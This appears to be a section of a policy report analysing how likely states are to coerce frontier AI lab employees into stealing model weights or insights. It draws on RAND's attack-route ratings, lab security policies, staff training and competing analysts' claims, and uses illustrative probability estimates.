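How much should the lack of a coerced case among the four lower anyone's estimate? Let s be the true share of state-linked insiders who acted under threat, and let q be how often a coerced case becomes public relative to a willing one. If q is 0.25, the public learns of coerced cases a quarter as often. Among public cases, willing insiders then appear in proportion to 1 − s and coerced ones in proportion to s × q. The chance that a given public case is a willing one is the first divided by the sum of the two, and the chance that all of n cases are willing is

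((1 − s) / (1 − s + sq))ⁿ

If half of all insiders are coerced, and coerced and uncoerced cases surface equally often, the chance that none of four known cases involves coercion is 0.5⁴, or 6 per cent. If coerced cases surface a quarter as often, they make up a fifth of known cases on average, and the chance rises to 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent.

| True coerced share (s) | Coerced cases surface twice as often (q = 2) | Equally often (q = 1) | Half as often (q = 0.5) | A quarter as often (q = 0.25) |
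|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 66% | 81% | 90% |
| 25% | 13% | 32% | 54% | 73% |
| 50% | 1% | 6% | 20% | 41% |
| 75% | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% | 11% |

*Chance that none of four public cases involves coercion.*

If an analyst initially thinks it equally likely that a tenth or a half of insiders are coerced, the four cases should make her 91 per cent confident in the lower share if q is 1, but only 69 per cent confident if q is 0.25. The cases favour the lower share either way, but at the lower value of q they should do little to persuade someone who had good reasons for the higher share.

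Even this may overstate the evidence from the four cases. Abouammo and Alzabarah allegedly worked for the same government through the same go-between, so their cases aren't independent. Alfozan may have had no link to any state. Counting the Twitter case once and leaving out Alfozan reduces n to 2. The chance of seeing no coercion if half of all insiders are coerced then rises to 25 per cent for q = 1 and 64 per cent for q = 0.25.

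The result therefore depends heavily on q, which nobody has measured. Coerced cases may surface more often than others. A threatened employee has a reason to go to the FBI that a well-paid spy lacks. Handlers' experience suggests that coerced agents try to break free as soon as they can. A defendant who acted under threat would also want to tell the court, because it might reduce the sentence.

But most of these reasons apply to people who refuse or confess, and the public may never hear about these people. An engineer who reports a threat before handing anything over never becomes an insider case. The FBI may keep her report secret or ask her to pretend to cooperate, as it did with Sebold, and her employer has little to gain from publicising it. If she helps the coercing state first and then confesses, prosecutors may decide she is more useful as a witness than as a defendant.

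Successful coerced thefts probably also leave less evidence than voluntary ones. Payments helped prosecutors build their case against Abouammo, and Ding presented his start-up to investors in Beijing, which someone acting out of fear would be unlikely to do. A coerced employee would have no unexplained income, second employer or application to a talent programme, and the threat may have reached her in a phone call from her father.

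A coerced theft may also take less time. Ding copied files for about a year and Alzabarah allegedly searched accounts for six months. If a thief had a 0.2 per cent chance of being caught each day (an invented figure), the total chance would be 52 per cent for a year of stealing and 0.4 per cent for a single theft over two days. The difference would be smaller for model weights, because labs try to detect people copying them quickly.

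Finally, courts may misclassify the coerced insiders they do see. An intelligence service can pay someone it has threatened, partly to give her something to hide, and investigators will find the payment rather than the threat. She may not correct the record, because describing the threat in open court could bring about the harm she gave in to avoid.

Coerced insiders who do what the state wants probably come to light less often than willing ones. A quarter as often (q = 0.25) seems a fair guess, but a half or a tenth would be hard to rule out. If a quarter is right, the four cases give a reason to doubt that most state-linked insiders are coerced, but they barely help distinguish a share of 5 per cent from one of 25 per cent.

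For a lab, the number of coerced insiders matters more than their share of all insiders. Suppose that 40 willing insiders have worked for foreign states at large technology firms and that one in ten were publicly exposed, which would produce the four known cases. Suppose also that each coerced insider had a 2.5 per cent chance of being exposed. If there were ten coerced insiders, the chance that none were exposed would be 78 per cent. If there were 100, it would be 8 per cent. The public record is therefore good evidence against large-scale coercion, but very weak evidence against a handful of cases.

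## Where security assessments place extortion

If a few lab employees have given in to threats, the cases may never reach newspapers or courts. Some security professionals know of operations the public doesn't, so their judgement can add to the public record. Two RAND studies gathered such judgements by a stated method and compared extortion with other routes for stealing from an AI lab. The first, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), scored each route for attackers of different strengths.

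### The 2024 ratings

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights or get closer to them. It graded attackers on a five-step scale of operational capacity, meaning the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur hacker | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
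| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the strongest states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The OC3 figures describe a criminal group. An insider acting alone has much less money but much better access, and RAND put both in the same category because defending against them costs about the same. The strongest states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations.

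Each route has a score from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker. A score of 1 means one attacker has at most a 20 per cent chance of succeeding against one target, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
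| Tricking staff, for example by email | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting known flaws in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Extending access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Extortion and bribery have the same score in every column. For an intelligence agency on a standard operation, nine of the 38 routes score higher than extortion, eight others score the same and 20 score lower. The nine are mostly ways of hacking the company or its suppliers. Placing a candidate scores lower than extortion at OC4, probably because the state has to train someone and get them hired first. At OC5, extortion and 19 other routes all get the top score, so the scale can't rank them against each other.

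RAND gives a criminal syndicate the same score for extortion as an intelligence agency, even though a syndicate can't refuse to renew a passport or order the police to detain someone's father. The category covers much more than pressure through relatives. It includes any threat of physical, legal or financial harm, as well as persuading someone to break a small rule and then threatening to expose them. Threats against family members are at the extreme end. The score of 4 is therefore an estimate of how often some form of extortion would work, and a state with power over an employee's family may succeed more or less often than that.

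The ratings also look dated. Distillation gets only a 2 at OC4, yet by 2026 Anthropic and US agencies were accusing Chinese companies of using it on an industrial scale. RAND marked distillation, but not extortion, as a route whose feasibility could change very quickly. Leaving extortion out seems right, since threatening someone depends much less on technology.

### What a score of 4 means

RAND's 60 to 80 per cent and the 20 per cent that the earlier worked example gave to threats measure different things. RAND counted an attack as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps remained. If extortion works 70 per cent of the time and the remaining steps work 29 per cent of the time, the whole theft succeeds about 20 per cent of the time.

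An agency can also approach several employees. If each has a one-in-five chance of giving in, the chance that at least one of five does is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), which is within the range for a score of 4. But if half of those who refuse report the approach, the chance that none of the five reports it is only about 8 per cent (0.6⁵). An operation could therefore do well by RAND's definition and still cause the scandal that made threats unattractive in the earlier comparison.

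RAND's scores are for an average technology company with only basic security. RAND published no second table for a well-defended lab, so the scores don't show whether better defences make extortion more or less attractive compared with hacking, which is the main question in the substitution argument.

RAND asked its experts to consider whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk, "when necessary to steal model weights". An agency might be willing to threaten an engineer's parents if nothing else would work, but never do it because hacking was enough. Hacking would usually be enough at the average company RAND had in mind.

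### Who did the rating

RAND interviewed 32 people: six government specialists in information security, six industry experts, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two experts on insider threats. The interviewees first estimated scores, then commented on drafts and debated them in workshops. Because some gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers, each score is a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average.

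Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND asked them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so a score could stand because few people had a firm opinion about it. Only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats, though some of the government staff may have worked on such cases too. The experts agreed fairly closely about hacking but differed widely about human intelligence, the category that includes extortion, and they disagreed more about strong attackers than about weak ones. The 4 for extortion at OC4 is therefore one of the less certain numbers in the table.

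The way RAND treated evidence may also have pushed scores up a little. It disregarded expert claims that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a group couldn't carry out an attack that similar groups had carried out. That is reasonable, but known cases can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible more easily than a claim that it is feasible.

### Feasible does not mean frequent

The experts disagreed even more about which attackers use each route, and how often, than about what is feasible. RAND's scores don't measure actual use, so the score for extortion is 4 whether a state attempts it ten times or never.

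Methods that are equally feasible may not be equally common. RAND rated extortion and bribery as equally feasible, but money accounted for about 19 times as many cases as blackmail in Taylor and Snow's data on American spies. Part of the gap comes from spies who volunteered, whom nobody had to bribe, and the data provide little evidence about threats to relatives. But a gap would also be expected if states can do both and usually prefer to pay.

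Secrecy may also make the count of known cases too low. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never learned of the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about. This is weaker evidence about coercion in particular, because they were describing all kinds of attack, and most of the routes RAND considered are technical.

In their ratings, the experts as a group thought extortion would usually work well enough to help a capable attacker. This contradicts the sceptical view that it would rarely work on a technology company. A sceptic has to argue instead that states seldom choose extortion, or that it seldom yields the model weights.

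### What changed in 2026

RAND's second study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, applies the same scale of attackers to algorithmic insights. It covers 44 routes in nine categories. Most come from the 2024 list, and the six new ones reflect that a thief can steal an insight by seeing or hearing it. They include listening devices, reading over someone's shoulder, former employees, and drawing out secrets in friendly conversation. The human intelligence category now also lists seduction separately, a tactic that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think suits the small, sociable world of AI research.

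The description of extortion hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but the ranking of human intelligence, the category that includes it, did. Opinions about human intelligence were scattered in 2024, while workshop participants in 2026 consistently called it the highest-priority threat. The explanation given for that ranking concerns employees who let something slip in conversation, at a conference or at a social event, rather than coercion. The examples of routes that experts thought even an amateur could use include exposed passwords, former employees and tricking staff, but not extortion.

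The published study gives no separate score for extortion. It refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing insights into compartments. Any such score would also be hard to compare with the 2024 one. The study reports that experts rated each route on a binary scale, and that the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a scale of 1 to 5. A 5 could therefore mean that nearly all the experts thought a route feasible, not that they thought it would work more than 80 per cent of the time. If all 20 experts thought extortion had a 60 per cent chance of working, and so called it feasible, it would get the top score.

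The group was also small. Twenty experts took part, half of them in person at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and only three had expertise in human intelligence attacks. The two studies share a framework and some researchers, so their matching findings about insiders are not independent.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each meant to stop attackers at the matching operational capacity.

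| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Measures most relevant to a coerced employee |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | OC1 | None aimed at coercion |
| ISL2 | OC2 | Security training; sharing sensitive research only with those who need it |
| ISL3 | OC3, including insiders | Screening new staff; watching for unusual behaviour; formal compartments |
| ISL4 | OC4 | Reporting relationships that carry a coercion risk; approval for foreign travel |
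| ISL5 | OC5 | Government-cleared staff only; stricter travel limits; possibly housing on site |

At ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive insights must tell the lab's insider-risk team about all relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. The study thus recommends that a lab plan for coercion only once it is defending itself against state intelligence agencies. ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice, and under the study's framework each organisation decides whether any of its insights justify going further.

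These measures would help with some kinds of pressure more than others. Travel limits stop a government from detaining an engineer when she visits home, but it could still threaten her parents there, and she would miss family events such as weddings. If employees report their relationships, the lab knows whom it may need to help, but they have to trust the lab enough to be truthful. The survey evidence on racial profiling suggests that some of the people most exposed to threats may not trust it that much.

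ISL5 is more drastic. For some insights, it would limit access to people cleared within one country's system, such as cleared US persons, and labs would not routinely share those insights with foreign nationals on staff. This would exclude many employees whom no state has threatened, but a naturalised American with a brother in Shanghai would keep her access if she passed the vetting. US investigators ask applicants about relatives abroad, so the vetting would probably catch more of these cases than a rule based on citizenship alone.

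An insider under state pressure is also hard to place on the scale. RAND put insiders at OC3 because it assumed they have much less money and expertise than an outside group of hackers. An employee coerced by an intelligence agency has both her own access and the agency's expertise. The agency can tell her which files matter, supply equipment and warn her about monitoring. A lab at ISL3 could fairly claim to resist most disgruntled employees, but a claim to resist coerced ones would be doubtful. Compartments are the one safeguard that works as well against a coerced employee, because they limit what she knows no matter who is helping her.

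### An attempt to put numbers on theft

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to estimate how much damage the theft of a particular insight would do. They mention forecasts that attempt this, and cite Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (April 2025). It accompanies *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, in which Chinese agents steal the weights of the leading American company's best model in early 2027.

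In the scenario, the thieves use the credentials of an employee with administrative access to the servers. The scenario leaves open whether this person is a willing helper, is coerced or doesn't know what is happening. The distinction doesn't matter to the scenario, since the credentials work the same way in each case. The scenario is therefore evidence that its writers thought an insider was the most natural route to the weights, but not evidence about how likely coercion is compared with bribery or deception. A scenario also has to pick one course of events, so a vivid account of a theft doesn't show how likely it is.

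### Which attackers the labs claim to resist

The labs have made their own security claims, mostly in their published policies on dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including all five frontier labs named at the start. These policies set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger protection. A lab may therefore promise to protect one model's weights from criminals but not from a foreign state.

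Anthropic has addressed the question most directly. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the version on METR's list, did not aim to protect against insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but its risk report from the same month still excludes the "sophisticated insiders" described earlier. That exclusion would cover an engineer in that group whether a state had bribed, threatened or planted her.

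Anthropic still has defences against her. A second person's approval and limits on outgoing data would hinder her as much as anyone else. Anthropic only declines to promise that they would be enough, which is more useful to outsiders than a general statement that a lab takes insider risk seriously.

**Google DeepMind's** Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) recommends security at about RAND's second level for most of the dangerous capabilities it covers, and at the fourth only for models that could automate AI research. The fourth level is the first that RAND designed to stop intelligence agencies, so the framework would call for protection against an insider coerced by a state only at its highest threshold.

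Both companies' positions are consistent with RAND's view that stopping states is very costly and may need government help. At least two leading labs, then, have not claimed that their ordinary protections would stop an employee acting under a foreign government's threats. States learn little from this, but it is a reason to doubt that a lab's published policy settles what a coerced employee could achieve.

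### What companies teach their staff

Staff training gives some idea of which approaches the companies expect. OpenAI's leaders have told employees that competitors and state-sponsored actors might offer them money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them, according to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article on the company's training, republished by Mint. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

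In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a spy keeps turning up with a child at a San Francisco playground, makes small talk with an employee who is there with their own child, and starts asking about work. Another is about a US diplomat in Russia. A foreign intelligence service sent a blond woman with champagne to the diplomat's hotel room, then a redheaded woman, and finally a young man. OpenAI also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff.

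The article doesn't mention threats to relatives. It comes closest when Randy Watt, an outside security consultant, says bad actors may look for personal secrets they can use to exploit or blackmail people. Seduction can also lead to blackmail, though the companies seem to present it mainly as a way to get close to someone.

A newspaper article based on unnamed sources can't cover a whole training programme, and a seductive stranger makes a better story than a worried phone call from a parent. The labs may also discuss family threats privately with the employees most likely to face them. If the labs leave the subject out, it may be because it concerns only some of the staff, and raising it in front of everyone could make colleagues suspicious of those employees. Still, the warnings match the public cases and the older doctrine on handling spies, which both suggest that a state usually begins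 with a pleasant approach.

If labs do leave threats out, they are missing a cheap defence. Suppose training told every employee whom to call and promised that no one would lose their job for reporting a threat, and this raised the share of refusers who report from one-half, as in the earlier example, to three-quarters. The chance of exposure would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and the value to the state of making threats would fall from 3 to −3.

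## Analysts who rank coercion high and analysts who rank it low

Analysts of AI espionage disagree about how often states threaten lab employees, which affects how much labs should prepare their staff. Some believe China already gets secrets out of American labs by pressuring employees through their families. Others think most insiders help willingly, for money, a career or a cause. Still others think China does well enough without insiders, or that suspicion of Chinese-born staff harms the United States more than the spies do. Almost all of them focus on China, so there is little analysis of coercion by Saudi Arabia or Iran.

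### The argument that states already use threats

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the fullest case for ranking coercion high. Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, a US firm that studies the national security risks of AI. They interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former government hackers and staff of leading labs, and concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. In their account, China's Ministry of State Security routinely presses ethnic Chinese people abroad, including some US citizens, through their relatives and property on the mainland. The pressure usually starts small, for example with a relative's healthcare or career, and can end with the relative in prison.

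If this is right, coercion is a standard method rather than a last resort. Coercion that starts small would also help explain why few cases become public, since an employee whose mother has trouble getting a hospital appointment may not be sure whether this is a threat.

The evidence is harder to judge because Harris and Harris cite unnamed intelligence professionals for the pattern of rising pressure, and their chapter on personnel describes no lab employee who gave in to it. They do report one theft of AI research. A former senior intelligence official told them that China had obtained unpublished Google work and made it widely available to Chinese university students. They don't explain how the work was obtained, so China could have used hacking, money or a threat.

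The Harrises' most vivid story is about students at Berkeley. According to a former national security executive, a power cut took down the campus internet, and Chinese students panicked because they had to check in at set times. The executive suggested that a missed check-in might mean somebody's mother did not get her insulin. The account passed from a dormitory assistant to counterintelligence staff, then to the executive, then to the Harrises, and the insulin seems to have been the executive's own illustration. Even if every detail is correct, the story shows a state monitoring its students, and nobody in it asked them to steal anything.

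Some earlier claims from the pair also rest on hearsay. The Washington Times (2024) reported Edouard Harris's account of a conversation between a lab worker and a security official, which he had heard about from another insider. Anonymous testimony still has some value, because people who have handled such cases often can't discuss them openly. But outsiders can't tell whether ten interviewees knew of ten separate cases or had all heard about the same one.

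Harris and Harris also give a reason to doubt that threats are common now. They think it safest to assume that China already knows every American lab's algorithmic secrets, because the secrets are so easy to steal. Lab researchers told them that some insights could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. A state has little need to threaten anyone at a lab this insecure. Their description of the labs therefore fits better with the substitution argument that threats will matter once security improves.

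Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives less direct support for ranking coercion high than his reputation as an alarmist might suggest. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) mentions threats to staff once, near the end of a long list of what intelligence agencies can do. He wrote that planting spies or "seducing, cajoling, or threatening employees" "happens effectively at large scales, but is less public". He doesn't separate threats from seduction or describe a case of either.

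Aschenbrenner gave much more space to hacking, loose talk at parties and money than to coercion. He imagined a Chinese lab offering $100 million to someone with all of an American lab's secrets in their head. He had also heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

Another argument starts from the Chinese state's power over its citizens. In *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources* (2023), Anna Puglisi, formerly the US National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia, said that Chinese scientists who deal with the Energy Department's laboratories "have to respond to the PRC's government or security services if they are asked", whatever their personal views. She cited four Chinese laws, including the 2017 intelligence law, and added that Beijing intimidates its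 critics, increasingly including citizens abroad.

Puglisi's point is strongest for a visiting scientist who will soon return to Beijing. It is weaker for an engineer who has lived in California for 12 years, especially if she is now a US citizen. "Have to respond" also describes what the state can demand, not how often officials ask or how many people stall or send something useless. Puglisi's list of the methods China uses to acquire technology includes conferences, company purchases and hacking, but not threats against employees.

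### Threats against emigrants who don't work at labs

China's treatment of other emigrants is better evidence that it would be willing to threaten lab staff. A speaker at a June 2026 House hearing said that "coercion plays a central role" in Chinese influence operations in American communities and institutions, and named family ties in China among the vulnerabilities that the Communist Party exploits (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

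*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) is more directly relevant to the labs. In it, Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's CSET, told a congressional commission that China had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to move there. He cited the Thousand Talents Program as temptation and Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make people Beijing wants return to China, as coercion. Fox Hunt mainly pursues alleged fugitives and people Beijing sees as threats, and Lohn gave no example of a researcher it had caught.

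The comparison with dissidents and fugitives is less helpful for judging whether threats would produce useful secrets. A state can easily see whether a dissident has stopped speaking out or a fugitive has returned. An engineer would have to commit a serious crime in the United States, and the officials threatening her could not easily check what she gave them unless it was a copy of the weights. Threats are generally better at making people stop doing something or return home than at making them do skilled work in secret.

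### Claims about spies that leave out threats

Some of the best-known warnings about the labs concern spies in general. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September, said on the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David's podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had got into both companies (NDTV, *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*). He named nobody and, as the Taiwanese news site UDN noted, gave no evidence (*Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, a former Anthropic researcher warns of Chinese spies).

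Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar "90% seguro"* (2026) reports Coxon as saying that staff talked about spies, sometimes as a joke, though he took the matter seriously. A researcher had told Harris and Harris a similar joke, that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work. Such jokes show that the suspicion is widespread inside labs, but they aren't separate pieces of evidence, because colleagues repeat them to each other and take them to new employers.

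The claim also supports Coxon's wider argument that American labs should slow down. He says a bigger lead would be worth little because China could steal whatever it needed to catch up. His argument gives him a reason to find the spies convincing, though he may still be right about them.

Coxon puts the chance that the two companies have any spies at 90 per cent. Estimating the chance of coercion also requires guessing how many spies there would be and how likely each is to be acting under threat. Suppose that likelihood is one in ten. If any spying would involve a single spy, the chance that the companies have a coerced one is 9 per cent. If it would involve ten, the chance that at least one is coerced is 59 per cent (0.9 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)).

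Former officials have used similarly broad terms. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), former national security adviser H.R. McMaster spoke of Chinese efforts to embed spies and researchers in American firms, which is placement rather than coercion.

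In April 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican senator, wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage (Senator Banks's office, 2026). His example was the former Google engineer convicted in January, who he said was motivated by Chinese national policies that encouraged the technology. Banks wanted to alarm the companies, and a threat against an engineer's family would have been a more alarming example if he had known of one he could publish.

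### Money, careers and belief

The main rival explanation is that insiders help willingly. ITIF attributes insider theft to patriotism or profit, and its account of Chinese talent programmes shows how a state can get secrets without threatening anyone.

Yu Long worked at United Technologies Research Center on projects involving the jet-engine maker Pratt & Whitney. In 2013 he expressed interest in the Thousand Talents Program, which accepted him. China asked him for documents from his work to back up the claims in his application. He said he wanted to help China "mature its own aircraft engines". US authorities arrested him in November 2014 after he tried to fly to China with papers on F-22 and F-35 fighter engines, and he later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to steal trade secrets.

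Officials got him to hand over his employer's documents by asking him to prove that he deserved a job he wanted. Better documents made a better application, so he had no reason to hold back the best material, whereas a threatened engineer has an incentive to withhold it.

The programmes also gave China many people to choose from. ITIF cites a 2019 New York Times report that 600 Thousand Talents recruits worked for US companies. Most may have done nothing illegal, but if one in twenty were willing to pass on secrets, China would have 30 insiders it did not need to coerce. The programme's successor targets, among others, people in senior positions at internationally known companies, which would include frontier labs.

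ITIF bases its ranking on cases that prosecutors could prove, which overrepresent willing helpers for the reasons given in the section on insider cases. These cases show that offers work and explain why a state would try them first, but they can't show how often threats follow when an employee refuses.

In November 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. The allegation is unproven, and it describes another friendly approach, not a threat. An affair could later give a state something to threaten him with, but not once he has told his employees about it.

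### Whether China needs insiders

Threats against lab employees would matter less if China could get what it wants from outside the labs. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has called such extraction "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. His wording leaves open the possibility that other theft and good Chinese research also contributed.

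Distillation is also weak evidence against the idea that China already has everything. If intelligence officers were passing every American training secret to Chinese companies, those companies would have less reason to question American chatbots through thousands of fraudulent accounts. But intelligence services may not share what they steal with private firms, and a company that knows a training method can still use the chatbots' answers as training data.

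The small gap between American and Chinese models fits all of these explanations, so analysts who already believe one of them will see the gap as confirmation. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets. Chinese models are about half a year behind, which he could reasonably see as a sign of leaks and the House committee sees as a sign of distillation. Lohn says Chinese systems are impressively capable regardless of how much theft contributed.

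Lohn also questions how badly China wants to steal models, calling its incentives "mixed". He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies aim for wide use by giving away cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. China blocks American AI services at home, and its government worries that a foreign model might contain hidden triggers, which an attacker can plant with as few as 250 documents in the training data. That worry would make the government hesitate to rely on a stolen American model.

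The situation he described was already changing when he testified in April 2026. Leading models had begun to offer an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic had not put its Mythos model on general sale, so China couldn't simply try it out. Distillation is also limited when a lab withholds a model. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has compared distillation to copying a classmate's homework, which can't earn a higher mark than the classmate's. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* (China already has spies in US AI labs), a Romanian report, quotes the remark. A government that wants the best unreleased model therefore needs to break in or find an insider.

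AI may also change what hackers can steal. Lohn points out that a thief with the blueprints of a complicated machine used to lack the engineers' experience of keeping it running. Companies now write down much of that experience for their AI agents, and a hacker can copy it, which makes threatened employees less useful as a source of know-how. But people now also record intimate conversations with AI systems, and Lohn warns that someone who stole the recordings could use them for coercion. A state could then coerce even employees who have no relatives abroad to threaten.

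### What suspicion costs

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, replied to Coxon on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible. He was objecting to the accusation of unnamed colleagues without evidence, and he gave no estimate of his own. Judging by the press coverage, he may have had in mind how such a claim gets reported. Coxon had accused nobody by nationality, but Antena 3 and UDN both followed the claim about hidden spies with MacroPolo's 38 per cent figure, a statistic about Chinese people that Antena 3 also misreported as the Chinese share of lab employees.

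Coxon told Bet-David that he didn't want a witch hunt. When Bet-David brought up Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not consider Chen a spy.

The best-documented precedent is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against China-linked economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. It found only a few cases of spying and upended many people's lives, according to binsider's *Silicon Valley's New Red Scare*. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, of hiding ties to China in grant applications, but dropped the case in January 2022. They brought similar charges against Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021.

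These failures are strong evidence that the method was flawed. Investigators looked for people with Chinese ties and then for something to charge them with, and they mostly found paperwork problems. The failures are much weaker evidence against coercion, because the cases against Chen and Hu concerned what they had disclosed to funders, and nobody claimed that a government had threatened them. A state could have been coercing a few scientists whom the Justice Department didn't prosecute.

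The damage went beyond the defendants. In the 2021 survey mentioned earlier, by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, scientists of Chinese descent were almost five times as likely as their colleagues to feel that the US government had racially profiled them. According to binsider, suspicion has since moved to Silicon Valley, where one woman stopped going to networking events after partygoers speculated that she might be working for the Chinese Communist Party.

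Suspicion may also make it harder for the labs to recruit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found signs that a growing number of talented Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China. It called the data limited, and the researchers could have many reasons for staying. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), which describes a memo seen by the New York Times.

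Puglisi, who ranks coercion high, said that there was no room for ethnic profiling in the United States, and that Beijing's exploitation of its diaspora harms the great majority of ethnic Chinese people, who have no part in it. She also thought that Beijing deliberately describes American security measures as profiling to distract from its own conduct. Both claims can be true, but a lab can't work out from either one how much protection it gets for a given amount of harm to its staff.

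### How suspicion could help the state that makes threats

The invented rates from the first section can illustrate that trade-off. One employee in five gives in to a threat, one in four of those can deliver something useful, and half of those who refuse report the approach. The state keeps approaching people until it gets something useful or someone reports it. Each attempt has a 0.05 probability of success (0.2 × 0.25) and a 0.4 probability of being reported (0.8 × 0.5), so the state's chance of succeeding before the first report is 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 11 per cent.

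A lab can lower that chance by limiting access, so that only one in eight employees who give in to coercion can deliver what the state wants. But if staff feel that the lab distrusts them, fewer may report threats.

| | Half of those who refuse report it | A quarter of those who refuse report it |
|---|---|---|
| One in four who give in can deliver | 11% | 20% |
| One in eight who give in can deliver | 6% | 11% |

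*Chance that the state gets something useful before anyone reports it.*

In this example, a security measure that halves what coerced employees can deliver achieves nothing if it also halves reporting. Measures that alienate staff without limiting access make things worse. Nobody has measured how far suspicion reduces reporting, and the effect could be small. A two-person rule for opening model weights probably doesn't reduce trust if it applies to everyone, so the problem is with measures aimed at a group.

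### Now, or when the lead is decisive

Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are talking about different years. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China had probably not yet grasped how powerful AI would become, and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts. He expected that to change, with AI becoming the top priority of every intelligence agency. Someone can accept that forecast and still say that coercion is rare today.

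In the incentive comparison, a state that added threats to hacking with a 30 per cent success rate gained 14 and lost 17. The gain would exceed the loss if the prize were worth only about 122 instead of 100, and it would reach 140 if the prize were worth 1,000. A state that saw AI as decisive would therefore use threats alongside hacking even if hacking worked well. The United States could retaliate harder in a crisis, which might increase the damage from exposure, but that damage would have to grow about tenfold to cancel the effect.

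A state could also coerce insiders to slow a rival down. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. A coerced employee could help with sabotage, and a single act might be enough. But if outsiders can disable a project as easily as the paper suggests, a rival has less need to coerce an employee.

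Aschenbrenner's own forecast has proved hard to check. He wrote that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. China had not overtaken the American labs by then, but he had not predicted that it would by that date. A theft of insights might be visible only in somewhat better Chinese models, which distillation would also produce.

### What the ranking means for hiring

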